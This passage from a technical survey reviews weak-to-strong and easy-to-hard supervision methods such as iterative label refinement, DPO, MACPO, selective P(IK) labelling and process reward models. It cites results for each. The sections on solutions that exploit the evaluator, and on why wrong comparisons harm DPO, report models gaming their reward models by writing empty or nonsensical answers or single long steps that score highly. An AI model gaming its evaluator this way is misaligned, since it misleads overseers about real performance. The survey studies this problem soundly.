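The split in the first step matters because a model tends to repeat the labels it trained on, including the wrong ones. Restarting from the base model also removes errors the previous student learned from labels that have since been replaced.

Ye and colleagues argue that the labels will improve as long as the comparisons are right more than half the time, but improvement also depends on how good the new answers are. Suppose that in 100 comparisons exactly one of the two answers is right, and the comparison model picks it 70% of the time. If the new answer is right in 60 cases, 42 wrong labels become right and 12 right labels become wrong. If the new answer is right in only 30 cases, 21 labels improve and 21 get worse, so the number of right labels stays the same. As the labels get better, new answers improve on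 them less often, and the same comparison model becomes less useful.

### The comparison with DPO

Ye and colleagues compared label refinement with several rounds of DPO, starting from a student fine-tuned on the same weak labels. They used GSM8K, a database-query test called BIRD, and SaferPaca, which mixes ordinary instructions with unsafe requests that the model should refuse. The models were Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B. Label refinement outperformed DPO in all four combinations of task and models.

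These are the student's GSM8K scores when the 2B model supervised the 7B model:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| DPO on pairs of a weak label and a new answer | 36.3 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 34.8 |
| cDPO, which allows for random errors in the comparisons | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| Label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

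DPO and label refinement differed by less than one point after the first round but by nearly four points after the fourth. Ye and colleagues had already improved DPO's results by keeping only the 15% of comparisons with the highest confidence. With all the comparisons, DPO scored about 32 in the first round.

The control in the second row compares a weak label with a student's answer, as label refinement does, but then trains the student on the result with DPO. The scores still fell, so label refinement's advantage did not come only from comparing better pairs of answers.

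When Ye and colleagues replaced the comparison model with a perfect judge that checked answers against the correct ones, DPO improved even students that had started from weak labels. So these results are a reason to avoid DPO when comparisons are unreliable, but not a general argument against preference optimization. Unreliable comparisons may also have contributed to DPO's losses in the Aligner experiments and on MATH. Ye and colleagues did not test forms of RLHF that train a separate reward model.

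### Why wrong comparisons do more harm in DPO

For a pair of answers, DPO minimises

L = −log σ(β · m)

m = [log π(y⁺) − log π₀(y⁺)] − [log π(y⁻) − log π₀(y⁻)]

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, π the model being trained and π₀ the model before DPO. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The margin m measures how far training has shifted the model from y⁻ towards y⁺.

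The setting β controls how far the model can move. For σ(β · m) to reach 0.9, the margin m must be about 2.2/β, which is 22 when β is 0.1 and 220 when β is 0.01. A small β therefore encourages large changes. If the comparison was wrong, these changes make the worse answer more likely and the better one less likely.

A small comparison model makes systematic mistakes, which don't cancel out over many pairs as random ones partly would. If it favours long solutions, for example, many pairs will push the student towards length, and in the next round the student will write even longer solutions for it to compare. The student then gets better at producing solutions the comparison model prefers and worse at the task, which is known as overoptimization. Systematic mistakes would also explain why versions of DPO designed for random errors helped so little.

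Ye and colleagues found that smaller values of β gave better results with perfect comparisons, but only a large β produced any improvement with the small model's comparisons. A large β keeps the student close to its starting point, which in this case included errors learned from weak labels. DPO could not correct those errors without also letting the student exploit the judge.

In label refinement, a wrong comparison gives one training example a worse answer or leaves a bad one in place. The student then trains by SFT, which had already produced students better than their labels. It learns to imitate the answers in the dataset and is not pushed away from rejected ones. Replacing labels changed the student more in a single round than DPO did, so caution alone doesn't explain why label refinement was safer.

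### People in a hurry

Ye and colleagues also tested the two methods with human supervisors. They hired online workers to write answers to 1,000 ordinary instructions, allowing one to two minutes for each, and fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on those answers. Workers then compared pairs of answers in two rounds for each method, spending 30 seconds to a minute on each pair.

One worker had explained "random forest" as a forest that does not appear on maps. The student proposed the correct meaning, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and the person comparing the two answers chose it. Workers preferred the student's answer with at least moderate confidence on more than 20% of the questions.

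Label refinement improved the student faster than DPO, according to GPT-4o's judgments. DPO with a large β improved it slowly, while DPO with a smaller β made quick gains and then levelled off. The researchers collected new DPO answers only from students trained with β = 0.1 and reused those comparisons for the other values of β, which may have disadvantaged them in the second round.

DPO helped here, whereas it mostly failed with the small comparison model. Ye and colleagues say these results look most like their simulations with unreliable answers and reliable comparisons. People can evidently pick the better answer to an everyday question even in a hurry. The study supports using human comparisons to repair a dataset, but it doesn't test the harder case where people can't tell which answer is better.

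Workers chose fewer of the student's answers in the second round. The answers may have become harder to judge, or the student may have had less room to improve.

### How errors build up when a student trains on its own answers

The comparisons in label refinement were necessary. When Ye and colleagues replaced the same share of labels with the student's answers but made no comparisons, performance fell on every task. They suggest this may be a case of model collapse, in which a model gradually gets worse as it trains repeatedly on generated text.

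Suppose a student gives the right answer to a certain kind of problem 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If its most likely answer becomes the new label, the label is wrong every time. The next student trains on these labels and gives the wrong answer more often. After a few rounds, the student may never produce the right answer, which leaves a filter or judge with no right answer to select. Checking whether the student's attempts agree won't catch the error, because they now agree on the wrong answer.

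Sampling answers instead of always taking the most likely one slows this process, but some correct answers still disappear by chance. Each student also learns small faults unrelated to the final answer, such as a missing explanation, and the next student trains on text that already contains them.

Label refinement slows this down by having each copy of the student answer questions it has not seen, limiting replacements to 15% and starting again from the base model. But only the comparisons add new information about which answer is right, so if they share the student's errors, those errors can still accumulate. On GSM8K, the student's score fell from 38.5 to 37.9 in the fourth round. This drop is too small to show collapse, but it suggests that the improvement had stopped.

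### MACPO: several weak teachers and one student

In *MACPO*, Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2024) try to avoid collapse by having models learn from each other's answers. Three small base models (Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b) act as weak teachers for Llama2-70b. All four models change each round, so the teachers can also learn from the student.

The experiments use human preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The teachers first train on preferred answers to half of the questions, and the student trains on weak labels for the other half. Lyu and colleagues also train a "negative" version of each teacher on bad answers, and a negative student on what the negative teachers write. The negative models then stay fixed.

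Each round then goes as follows:

1. Every teacher answers each question.
2. The student calculates how probable it finds each answer, and the most probable one (measured by perplexity, an average over tokens) becomes the preferred answer.
3. The negative student writes the rejected answer.
4. The student trains on these pairs with DPO, plus a small SFT term that makes the preferred answers more likely.
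5. The student answers the questions, and each teacher trains in the same way, with the student's answer as preferred and one from its own negative version as rejected.

Lyu and colleagues argue that a model should learn good behaviour from other models' answers, because its own good answers contain little that is new to it. They also argue that it should learn what to avoid from its own bad answers, because those contain the mistakes it is likely to make. The perplexity filter conflicts slightly with the first argument, since it selects the teacher's answer that is already most predictable to the student.

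A separate reward model scored the results from 0 to 100. The table shows average scores over the three test sets and includes two methods in which the student generates much of its own training data. Self-rewarding has the student rate its own answers, and SPIN trains the student to prefer the weak labels to its own answers.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 51.62 | 46.02 | – |
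| Self-rewarding | 54.96 | 56.57 | 55.62 |
| MACPO | 59.47 | 67.35 | 67.85 |

Plain fine-tuning on weak labels scored 49.41. MACPO scored far higher, but nearly all of its improvement came in the first two rounds, and the third added half a point. With one teacher, the student got worse after the second round on all three test sets. When the researchers replaced the teachers' answers with the student's own, the student began to decline from the second round. Adding teachers improved the scores and delayed the decline, probably because their answers were more varied. The experiment ended after three rounds, so it does not show whether three teachers would have prevented the decline.

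Human judges also preferred MACPO to self-rewarding. On 100 questions from each of the three test sets, MACPO won 80 comparisons and lost 11, won 66 and lost 19, and won 56 and lost 16.

These results seem to conflict with the failure of DPO in the experiments by Ye and colleagues. But Lyu and colleagues preferred answers from a model trained on good behaviour to answers from a model trained on bad behaviour, instead of asking a small model which of two similar answers was better. This ordering is likely to be right much more often than a small model's judgement, particularly on tone and safety. It would be much harder to arrange for mathematics, where a model trained on good solutions still makes many mistakes.

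The pairs also draw on human judgments that plain fine-tuning on weak labels does not use, because the negative teachers trained on answers that people had marked as bad. Part of MACPO's lead may therefore come from this extra data rather than from the exchange between models. MACPO's answers can also be much longer. When asked whether Bali is an interesting place to visit, models trained with most of the other methods gave a few sentences, while the MACPO model described beaches, temples, food and activities. The small teachers eventually scored higher than 70B students trained with the other methods, which suggests that the score depends more on how a model answers than on its knowledge.

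### Skipping the label when the student knows the answer

Another option is to use the weak supervisor only on questions the strong model cannot answer by itself. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train a classifier to estimate P(IK), the probability that the strong model knows the answer. The classifier is the strong model with a small added output layer.

The classifier was trained on the strong model's answers to ARC, a collection of science questions, with each answer marked right or wrong. It learned to predict the probability that the model would get a question right, called P(IK). On the test task, the strong model keeps its own answer when P(IK) is above 0.8 and otherwise uses the weak label.

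Lang and colleagues also adjust the weak labels that remain. Each new label is 90% the original label and 10% a weighted average of the labels on other questions, with more weight on questions that the model represents similarly. If a weak label is 0.3 and the average for similar questions is 0.8, the adjusted label is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35. The adjustment therefore switches a label from one answer to the other only if the label was already close to the boundary between them.

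The strong student was Qwen-14B, and the supervisors were GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B. The tests were yes-or-no versions of SciQ (science), BoolQ (reading comprehension) and CosmosQA (everyday reasoning about short passages):

| Supervisor | Test | Weak floor | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective method | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
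| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

The selective method scored highest every time, though sometimes by very little. On BoolQ with Qwen-1.8B, it scored 83.39, while another variation on the training loss scored 83.33.

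The correct ARC answers account for part of the gain. In one control, Lang and colleagues trained the student and the classifier together but never used the classifier to choose labels. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, joint training alone improved on plain fine-tuning by 1.9 points on SciQ, 1.7 on BoolQ and 0.9 on CosmosQA. The full method added another 0.6, 0.8 and 1.6 points, so on SciQ and BoolQ the student gained more from the additional training on ARC than from skipping weak labels.

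The method also depends on the classifier working on unfamiliar tasks. Lang and colleagues measured this by the chance that a question the model could answer received a higher P(IK) than one it could not, so 50% is no better than guessing. The classifier trained on ARC scored 89% on SciQ and about 80% on BoolQ and CosmosQA. Lang and colleagues describe the transfer as decent, but it failed on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, where the classifier scored 48%. Even a classifier trained on GSM8K reached only 69%. If a strong model is confidently wrong on such problems, the selective method will discard a correct weak label and train the model on its own mistake.

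### Errors that more data cannot remove

These methods all improve on plain fine-tuning, but Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, argue that repairing labels has limits. In the method they call "label refinement", the strong model sees the supervisor's answers in its prompt, writes new answers and trains on those. Yang and colleagues' first stage, in which Llama2-70b solved problems after seeing four of the supervisor's solutions, is an example. Ye and colleagues tested a different method under the same name.

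The argument depends on a simple model of what alignment does. Somerstep and colleagues assume that a language model contains several hidden "concepts", such as different personas, and answers each question according to one of them. If k is the concept, the correctly aligned model answers with probability

q(y | x) = Σ_k q(k | x) · p(y | x, k)

The base model already has p(y | x, k), the way of answering, for every concept k. Alignment only elicits them by changing q(k | x), how often the model uses each concept. The weak supervisor uses the right concepts but makes its own errors in applying them, and the strong model has no information about those errors.

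In their analysis, plain training on weak labels leads to a compromise between the base model and the supervisor. If the right numerical answer is 100, the base model says 90 and the supervisor says 106, an equal mixture gives 98. More weak labels only make the student more certain of 98. In general, if e_base and e_weak are the two errors and η is the weight on the base model, the remaining squared error is

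(η · e_base + (1 − η) · e_weak)²

This is zero only if the errors happen to cancel out. (The coefficients in the paper's own bound differ slightly, apparently because of a slip in expanding the square.)

Relabelling avoids copying the supervisor's wording and mistakes directly, because the strong model writes the new answers and uses the weak examples only to infer which concept to apply. But it can never be completely sure which concept is right. If the prompt makes it 90% certain of the right one, about 10% of the new labels will come from the wrong one, however many questions it relabels. Adding examples to each prompt could reduce this error if the right concept explains them best, but could increase it if the supervisor's errors make another concept look more likely.

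Somerstep and colleagues show that another procedure could, in theory, reach the correct answer with enough data. It estimates the concepts in the strong model's answers and in the weak labels, matches them, and combines the strong model's way of answering with the supervisor's choice of concept. The concepts must be distinct enough to separate and match, and the researchers do not claim that the procedure is practical for tasks such as mathematics.

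They used a simplified version to teach GPT-4o-mini a persona. They sorted the strong model's own answers into groups, picked the group most similar to the weak labels and fine-tuned the model on it. Training directly on weak labels made the model less accurate. Relabelling preserved its accuracy but did not fully transfer the persona, while the grouping method did both. Like the label refinement of Ye and colleagues, the grouping method used text from the strong model and the weak supervisor only to choose among the answers.

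The GSM8K test is less informative about the theory. The weak supervisors were versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma fine-tuned on good solutions, and the student was GPT-3.5 Turbo. Relabelling worked better than training on the weak solutions, but neither matched training on solutions from GPT-4o. GPT-4o is a much stronger teacher, so its solutions could be better for many reasons. To test whether the error is permanent, the researchers would have had to relabel more questions and check whether the gap stopped closing.

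The theory applies directly to plain fine-tuning on weak labels and to relabelling with weak examples in the prompt. It doesn't cover iterative label refinement or MACPO, because it includes neither comparisons between answers nor supervisors that improve over several rounds. A comparison model with systematic errors could well leave a permanent error too, but that would need a separate proof. The selective method mixes weak labels with the student's own answers, as in the first part of the analysis, but it chooses between them for each question and uses correct answers from another dataset.

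Somerstep and colleagues also note that plain training on weak labels can succeed under other theories with different assumptions. Their main analysis also does not cover methods that steer with the difference between two small models, because these methods use the weak model from before its tuning, not just the labels it produces afterwards.

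## Evaluators trained on easy problems and used on hard ones

Filtering weak labels favours easy questions as a side effect, but some researchers choose easy questions on purpose. People can often label easy problems reliably even in fields where they can't solve the hard ones. A student model trained on those labels has few wrong answers to copy, but its training data includes no good answers to hard problems.

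In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues train a reward model on easy problems and use it to score a strong model's solutions to hard ones. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so they expect a model's ability to check solutions to extend further beyond its training data than its ability to find them.

### Training on easy solutions

Sun and colleagues gave the models worked solutions for levels 1 to 3 of MATH and only the questions for the two hardest levels, 4 and 5. The strong models were Llemma-7B and Llemma-34B, which had received extra pretraining on mathematics.

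Before using an evaluator, they tested how far SFT on easy solutions would go by itself. These are scores in per cent on 500 problems from all five levels, with one answer per problem:

| Model | Source of solutions | SFT on all levels | SFT on easy levels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | MetaMath | 31.4 | 30.0 |
| 34B | MetaMath | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| 7B | PRM800K | 20.6 | 19.8 |
| 34B | PRM800K | 25.6 | 24.8 |

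Leaving out the hard solutions lowered the totals only slightly, but these totals include the easy levels. The percentages in the paper imply that 262 of the 500 problems are hard. The 7B model solved 36 of those after training on all the MetaMath solutions, 39 after training on the easy ones and 40 after training on the hard ones. Easy solutions were about as useful as hard ones, but with either set the model solved no more than about 15% of the hard problems.

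The solutions also came from stronger models. ChatGPT wrote the ones in MetaMath, and a version of GPT-4 without chat training wrote the ones in PRM800K.

### Scoring steps and results

Sun and colleagues compared two standard kinds of evaluator. An outcome reward model estimates whether a solution reaches the right answer. They trained theirs by having the language model write 32 solutions to each easy question and checking the final answers. A process reward model estimates whether each step is correct. People had labelled the steps in the PRM800K dataset by hand. The step labels for MetaMath came from Math-Shepherd, an automatic method that has a model continue from each step and checks how often it reaches the right answer.

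They also trained a combined model on both kinds of PRM800K data. On balanced test sets, where guessing would score 50%, it classified 79.8% of steps and 74.4% of final results correctly. The process model did about as well on steps (80.4%) but worse on results (63.5%). The outcome model scored 64.3% on steps and 71.7% on results.

An evaluator that misjudges a quarter of solutions can still be useful if it scores many of them. In weighted voting, the strong model writes many solutions to one problem, and the evaluator gives each step a probability p of being correct. The score of a solution is the product of its step probabilities:

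score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The scores of all solutions with the same final answer are then added together, and the answer with the highest total wins.

Suppose a model writes five two-step solutions. Three of them give the answer 36, with scores of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The other two give the answer 10, with scores of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A majority vote would choose 36, but adding up the scores for each answer favors 10, by 1.26 to 0.35.

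The paper includes a real case with these two answers. The problem is to find the length of a hallway that a robot crosses in 90 seconds, given that it takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre. The right answer is 10 metres, but 139 solutions gave 36 and only 99 gave 10. One of the wrong solutions set 1/2.5 equal to x/90, mixing kilometres per hour with metres per second. The evaluator's scores totalled 23.7 for the solutions that gave 10 and 11.3 for those that gave 36, so the right answer won. The problem was level 5, and the evaluator had trained only on levels 1 to 3.

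### How much the evaluator added

The paper's best result, 52.5% across all five levels, came from the 34B model with 1,024 solutions per problem. Much of the improvement came from generating so many solutions. Simple majority voting over 256 solutions alone raised the score of the 34B model trained on easy problems from 24.8% to 46.0% with PRM800K, and from 32.2% to 43.4% with MetaMath. Sun and colleagues report that the evaluator's advantage over majority voting was larger on the hard levels. The evaluator was most useful in algebra and precalculus, and least useful in counting and probability.

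They also paired evaluators and generators of different sizes. The 34B evaluator considerably improved the 7B model's results, and the 7B evaluator still improved the 34B model's. The second pairing is the closest to weak-to-strong supervision because a small model guides a larger one, though the small model only judges which of the larger model's solutions to trust.

On many level 5 problems, even a very large number of attempts contained no correct solution for an evaluator to choose.

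Sun and colleagues trained Code Llama 34B and an outcome reward model on introductory problems from APPS, a collection of programming problems, then tested both on 400 interview and competition problems. Code Llama solved 19 problems when it wrote one program for each. When it wrote 16 and the reward model chose one, the number rose to 35. For 63 problems, at least one of the 16 programs was correct, so the reward model failed to choose a correct program for 28 problems that had one.

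### Reinforcement learning with the evaluator

Choosing among hundreds of solutions takes a lot of compute, so Sun and colleagues also used the process reward model to train the language model. They tried DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning. The reward came partly from an answer key on easy problems and entirely from the evaluator on hard ones.

These are the main results for the 7B model with MetaMath data, in per cent:

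| Training | Questions used | Source of reward | Easy levels | Hard levels | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | Easy | – | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| PPO | Easy | Answer key | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| DPO | Easy | Answer key and evaluator | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| PPO | All | Easy answer key and evaluator | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| DPO | All | Easy answer key and evaluator | 49.6 | 10.7 | 29.2 |
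| PPO | All | Answer key for all questions | 50.8 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

The paper's headline result of 34.0% beat the previous best of 33.0%, which came from a model trained on all five levels. The 34.0% represents 26 more correct answers than the SFT model gave, but 23 of these were on easy problems. On hard problems, the number of correct answers rose only from 39 to 42.

The table also gives little evidence that scoring solutions to hard questions helped. DPO reached the same scores without hard questions, and when it used them, the number of hard problems it solved fell from 39 to 28. (The paper's rule for choosing DPO pairs requires an answer key, which these questions lacked, so the researchers must have used another rule for them.) DPO also did badly with unreliable comparisons in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, and an evaluator trained on easier problems may have been unreliable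 here too.

The results with PRM800K are somewhat better. PPO with the evaluator on all questions raised the score on hard problems from 12.2% (32 correct answers) to 14.9% (39). PPO on easy questions with only an answer key reached 37 correct answers.

Sun and colleagues found that models trained with the evaluator did better than models trained with an answer key for every question, even though an answer key makes no mistakes. Models trained with PPO also did better on hard problems when the answer key covered only the easy questions than when it covered all of them. Part of the evaluator's advantage therefore seems to arise because models trained with the full answer key were rewarded on hard questions only for a correct final answer, which they seldom reached.

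Correct answers to hard problems also had a small influence on these experiments, because the researchers decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on 500 separate problems from all five difficulty levels.

### Judging harder problems

Later tests measured how quickly evaluators lose accuracy as problems get harder. ProcessBench is a collection of solutions in which human experts have marked the mistakes. Its problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two sets of olympiad problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The table combines results from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) and *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025):

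| Process reward model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |

Each score is the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of flawed solutions in which the evaluator finds the first mistake, and the share of correct solutions it accepts. The model trained on PRM800K found the first mistake in 53.1% of flawed solutions on GSM8K but only 29.8% on Omni-MATH, which has the hardest problems. The share of correct solutions it accepted fell less, from 95.3% to 86.1%. Some of the decline may come from longer solutions, which give the evaluator more steps to check.

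The March 2025 paper on training data has a more optimistic conclusion. It reports that a 1.5B evaluator trained only on MATH outperformed Skywork's 1.5B model on both olympiad sets, and cites this as evidence of strong transfer from easier problems to harder ones. The evidence is weak, because Skywork's model does badly on those sets.

*Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) separates two causes of such errors. An evaluator may misjudge solutions because the questions are harder than those it was trained on. It may also misjudge a solution to a familiar question because another model writes its steps differently. Both causes apply when a small evaluator scores a much larger model's solutions to hard problems.

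An evaluator can also learn to judge how hard a problem is instead of whether the solution is right. A language model's solutions to the easiest problems are nearly all right, and its solutions to the hardest are nearly all wrong. *Heimdall* (2025) warns that training on these solutions may make an evaluator too optimistic about easy problems and too pessimistic about hard ones. Sun and colleagues reduced this risk in their outcome reward model by keeping the ratio of right to wrong solutions for each problem between 1:3 and 3:1.

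### Solutions that exploit the evaluator

The harder a developer optimizes against an evaluator, the more its errors matter. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives a simple model of what happens when an evaluator picks the best of N answers. If ρ is the correlation between its scores and the answers' true quality, the expected gain is

gain = ρ × (gain from a perfect evaluator)

In a simulation, an evaluator with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 choosing from 4,096 answers achieved 50.2% of the perfect evaluator's gain. If the correlation fell from 0.8 on easy problems to 0.4 on hard ones, the evaluator would be half as useful but still help.

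This model assumes that the relation between score and quality stays the same as N grows. But real evaluators have particular weaknesses, and a search over many answers tends to find them. As *Proof-Carrying Cognition* recounts, Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that optimizing answers against a fixed reward model keeps raising their scores, while their true quality peaks and then falls.

Sun and colleagues suspect this kind of overoptimization in their own results. Weighted voting worked better than taking the highest-scoring solution, although earlier studies had found little difference. Choosing by highest score can give a wrong answer if just one solution is overrated, whereas a wrong answer wins a weighted vote only if several solutions that reach it get high scores.

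Reinforcement learning creates a greater risk. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes models that learned to give empty or nonsensical answers that still earned high scores. With a different evaluator, the model put its whole solution into one long step, plausibly because fewer steps give an evaluator fewer chances to assign a low score. For example, if every step scores 0.95 and the evaluator multiplies the scores, a 5-step solution gets 0.77 and a 20-step solution gets 0.36.

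An example in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* shows how much a model's style can change during reinforcement learning. The problem is to find the surface area, in square inches, of a cube with a volume of one cubic foot. The correct answer is 864. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered 6 in one paragraph. Afterwards it wrote many very short steps, such as "So s = 1", and again answered 6. Most of these steps are correct if the unit is feet, so an evaluator that looks for false statements might not notice the missing conversion.

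### Easy examples in place of hard ones

The SFT results raise the broader question of whether models need hard examples at all. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) studied this without an evaluator, by giving models easy or hard examples to learn from and testing them only on hard questions.

The study used seven measures of difficulty. Six reflect what people find hard: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh uses the errors of several 7B models, to represent questions that are hard for a weaker supervisor. The hardest questions often differed from one measure to another.

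To compare the two kinds of examples, Hase and colleagues defined the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

All three scores come from the same strong model on hard questions. "Easy" and "hard" refer to the examples it learned from, and "unsupervised" means it was given none. If the easy score is 58, the hard score is 60 and the unsupervised score is 50, SGR is 8/10, or 0.8. SGR uses the strong model's unsupervised score as its baseline, whereas PGR uses the weak supervisor's score.

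With eight or ten examples in the prompt of Llama-2-70B, SGR was between about 70% and 100% on all four tests:

| Test | Easy examples | Hard examples | SGR, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | High school | College | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
| GSM8K | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 0.79 ± 0.60 |
| StrategyQA (trivia) | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 0.72 ± 0.93 |

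The ARC result is convincing, but the others are very uncertain. The StrategyQA interval runs from below zero to well above 1. The paper calls its main results statistically significant, but the p-values for MMLU and StrategyQA are both 0.079, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Hase and colleagues interpret the results as elicitation of knowledge the model already had, since ten easy questions can't teach it college physics. On GSM8K, Llama-2-70B solved 4.8% of problems of all difficulties with no examples and 56.2% with eight. The examples probably helped in large part by showing the model how to write out a solution. The researchers argue that more than format is involved, because trivially simple examples in the right format worked less well than real ones. They tested this on MMLU and StrategyQA, but not on GSM8K, where the effect of format was probably greatest.

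Easy examples became less useful as the gap in difficulty widened. On college questions, SGR was 74% with eighth-grade science examples and 57% with third-grade ones. Hase and colleagues also could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions in pretraining.

Training on easy data can work better than training on hard data when the hard data has more labeling mistakes. In a simulation on MMLU, a model trained on high-school questions with 10% wrong labels did better on college questions than the same model trained on college questions with 20% wrong labels.

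### Difficult for people or for models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a much less optimistic conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They argue that earlier studies separated easy from hard questions badly, because people and language models find different questions difficult.

They took results for thousands of language models from a public leaderboard and estimated difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. If θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is

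P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

A model whose ability (θ) equals the question's difficulty (β) has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. The method finds the values of θ and β that best fit the models' right and wrong answers.

These estimates often correlated only weakly with human measures of difficulty. The strongest correlation was 0.56, with answer length on MATH. The number of reasoning steps correlated with the estimates at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. An "easy" training set chosen by people may therefore include many questions that are hard for models. In that case, good results on the "hard" set don't show that a model has generalized beyond the difficulty of its training data.

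Kordi and colleagues divided each of six tests into ten equal groups by difficulty. They fine-tuned models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty, and the benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. When the gap was large, the models sometimes did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, training on the easiest group helped with other easy questions but not with the harder half. Training on the hardest questions also often failed to help with easy ones.

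This is good evidence against assuming that easy data will be enough, but it doesn't directly refute the earlier results, because Hase and colleagues asked whether easy examples work as well as hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues asked whether training at one level improves a model at another. On ARC, training on any group changed the scores very little, so there was hardly any benefit to transfer.

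The training sets were also small. MATH had 1,324 questions in this study, or about 132 per group, and each model made five passes through its group. The models had already learned to follow instructions, so such narrow training could have damaged their existing abilities. The hardest group may contain a larger share of questions with wrong answer keys, since capable models would appear to fail those. The study used only SFT, so it didn't test whether evaluators transfer better than the models they judge.

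### Reinforcement learning on easy problems

The training method seems to matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes Qwen models trained on 802 simpler planning tasks and tested on more complex ones. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the harder tasks. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem, improved it most. But when the test tasks presented a procedure in a different form from the training tasks, the benefit was close to zero or negative.

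*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) also reports good results in mathematics. Its method, EasyRL, starts from easy labelled problems, which make up 10% of the data, and then improves the model over several rounds. The largest gains were 12.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 7.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 3.5% for a 3B Llama model.

Easy problems are attractive for reinforcement learning because a model can't learn from a problem it never solves. If every attempt earns a reward of zero, training has no better attempt to favour. *POPE* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the problems in a large mathematics collection, even with 32 attempts at each. Adding easy problems did not fix this. The model improved on the easy problems first, while progress on the hard ones was slow and often stalled or reversed.

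Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, found that easy tasks help at the start but lead to overfitting unless training gradually moves on to harder ones. Moving on to harder tasks doesn't help when nobody can check their answers. An evaluator that scores individual steps could in principle provide a reward on such tasks, even if no attempt reaches the right answer, but it would have to judge those steps accurately.

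A problem can also be easy to check without being easy to solve. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), training on problems whose answers a simple program could verify gave a score of 39.63. Training on problems with harder-to-verify answers, using a language model as the judge, gave 43.41. Part of the gain came from the choice of problems, because training on the easily verified ones with the same kind of judge gave only 41.18. Training only on problems with simple checks can therefore leave out useful ones.

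The most basic limit is that hard problems may require skills that easy ones don't. For example, if no easy solution contains a proof by induction, the student doesn't practise writing one and the evaluator doesn't learn to recognise a sound one. A model may also have the necessary skill but fail to use it.

In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) found an example of this with artificial puzzles. Each puzzle gives the program for a function f and an output y, and the model must find several different inputs x that produce y. For example, if f replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, the inputs 38 and 83 both give 33. The model can work backwards from each digit of the output, or guess whole inputs and test them.

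They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on puzzles that gave an output of four to six digits and asked for two inputs. It solved about 90% of similar puzzles with new functions, usually by working backwards. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the puzzles asked for three to six inputs. When the functions changed the length of the string, which none of the training functions did, accuracy fell to 6%. On that test and two others with longer outputs, the model worked backwards in fewer than half of its solutions, compared with 85% on familiar puzzles. In most failures, the model guessed digits until it ran out of space.

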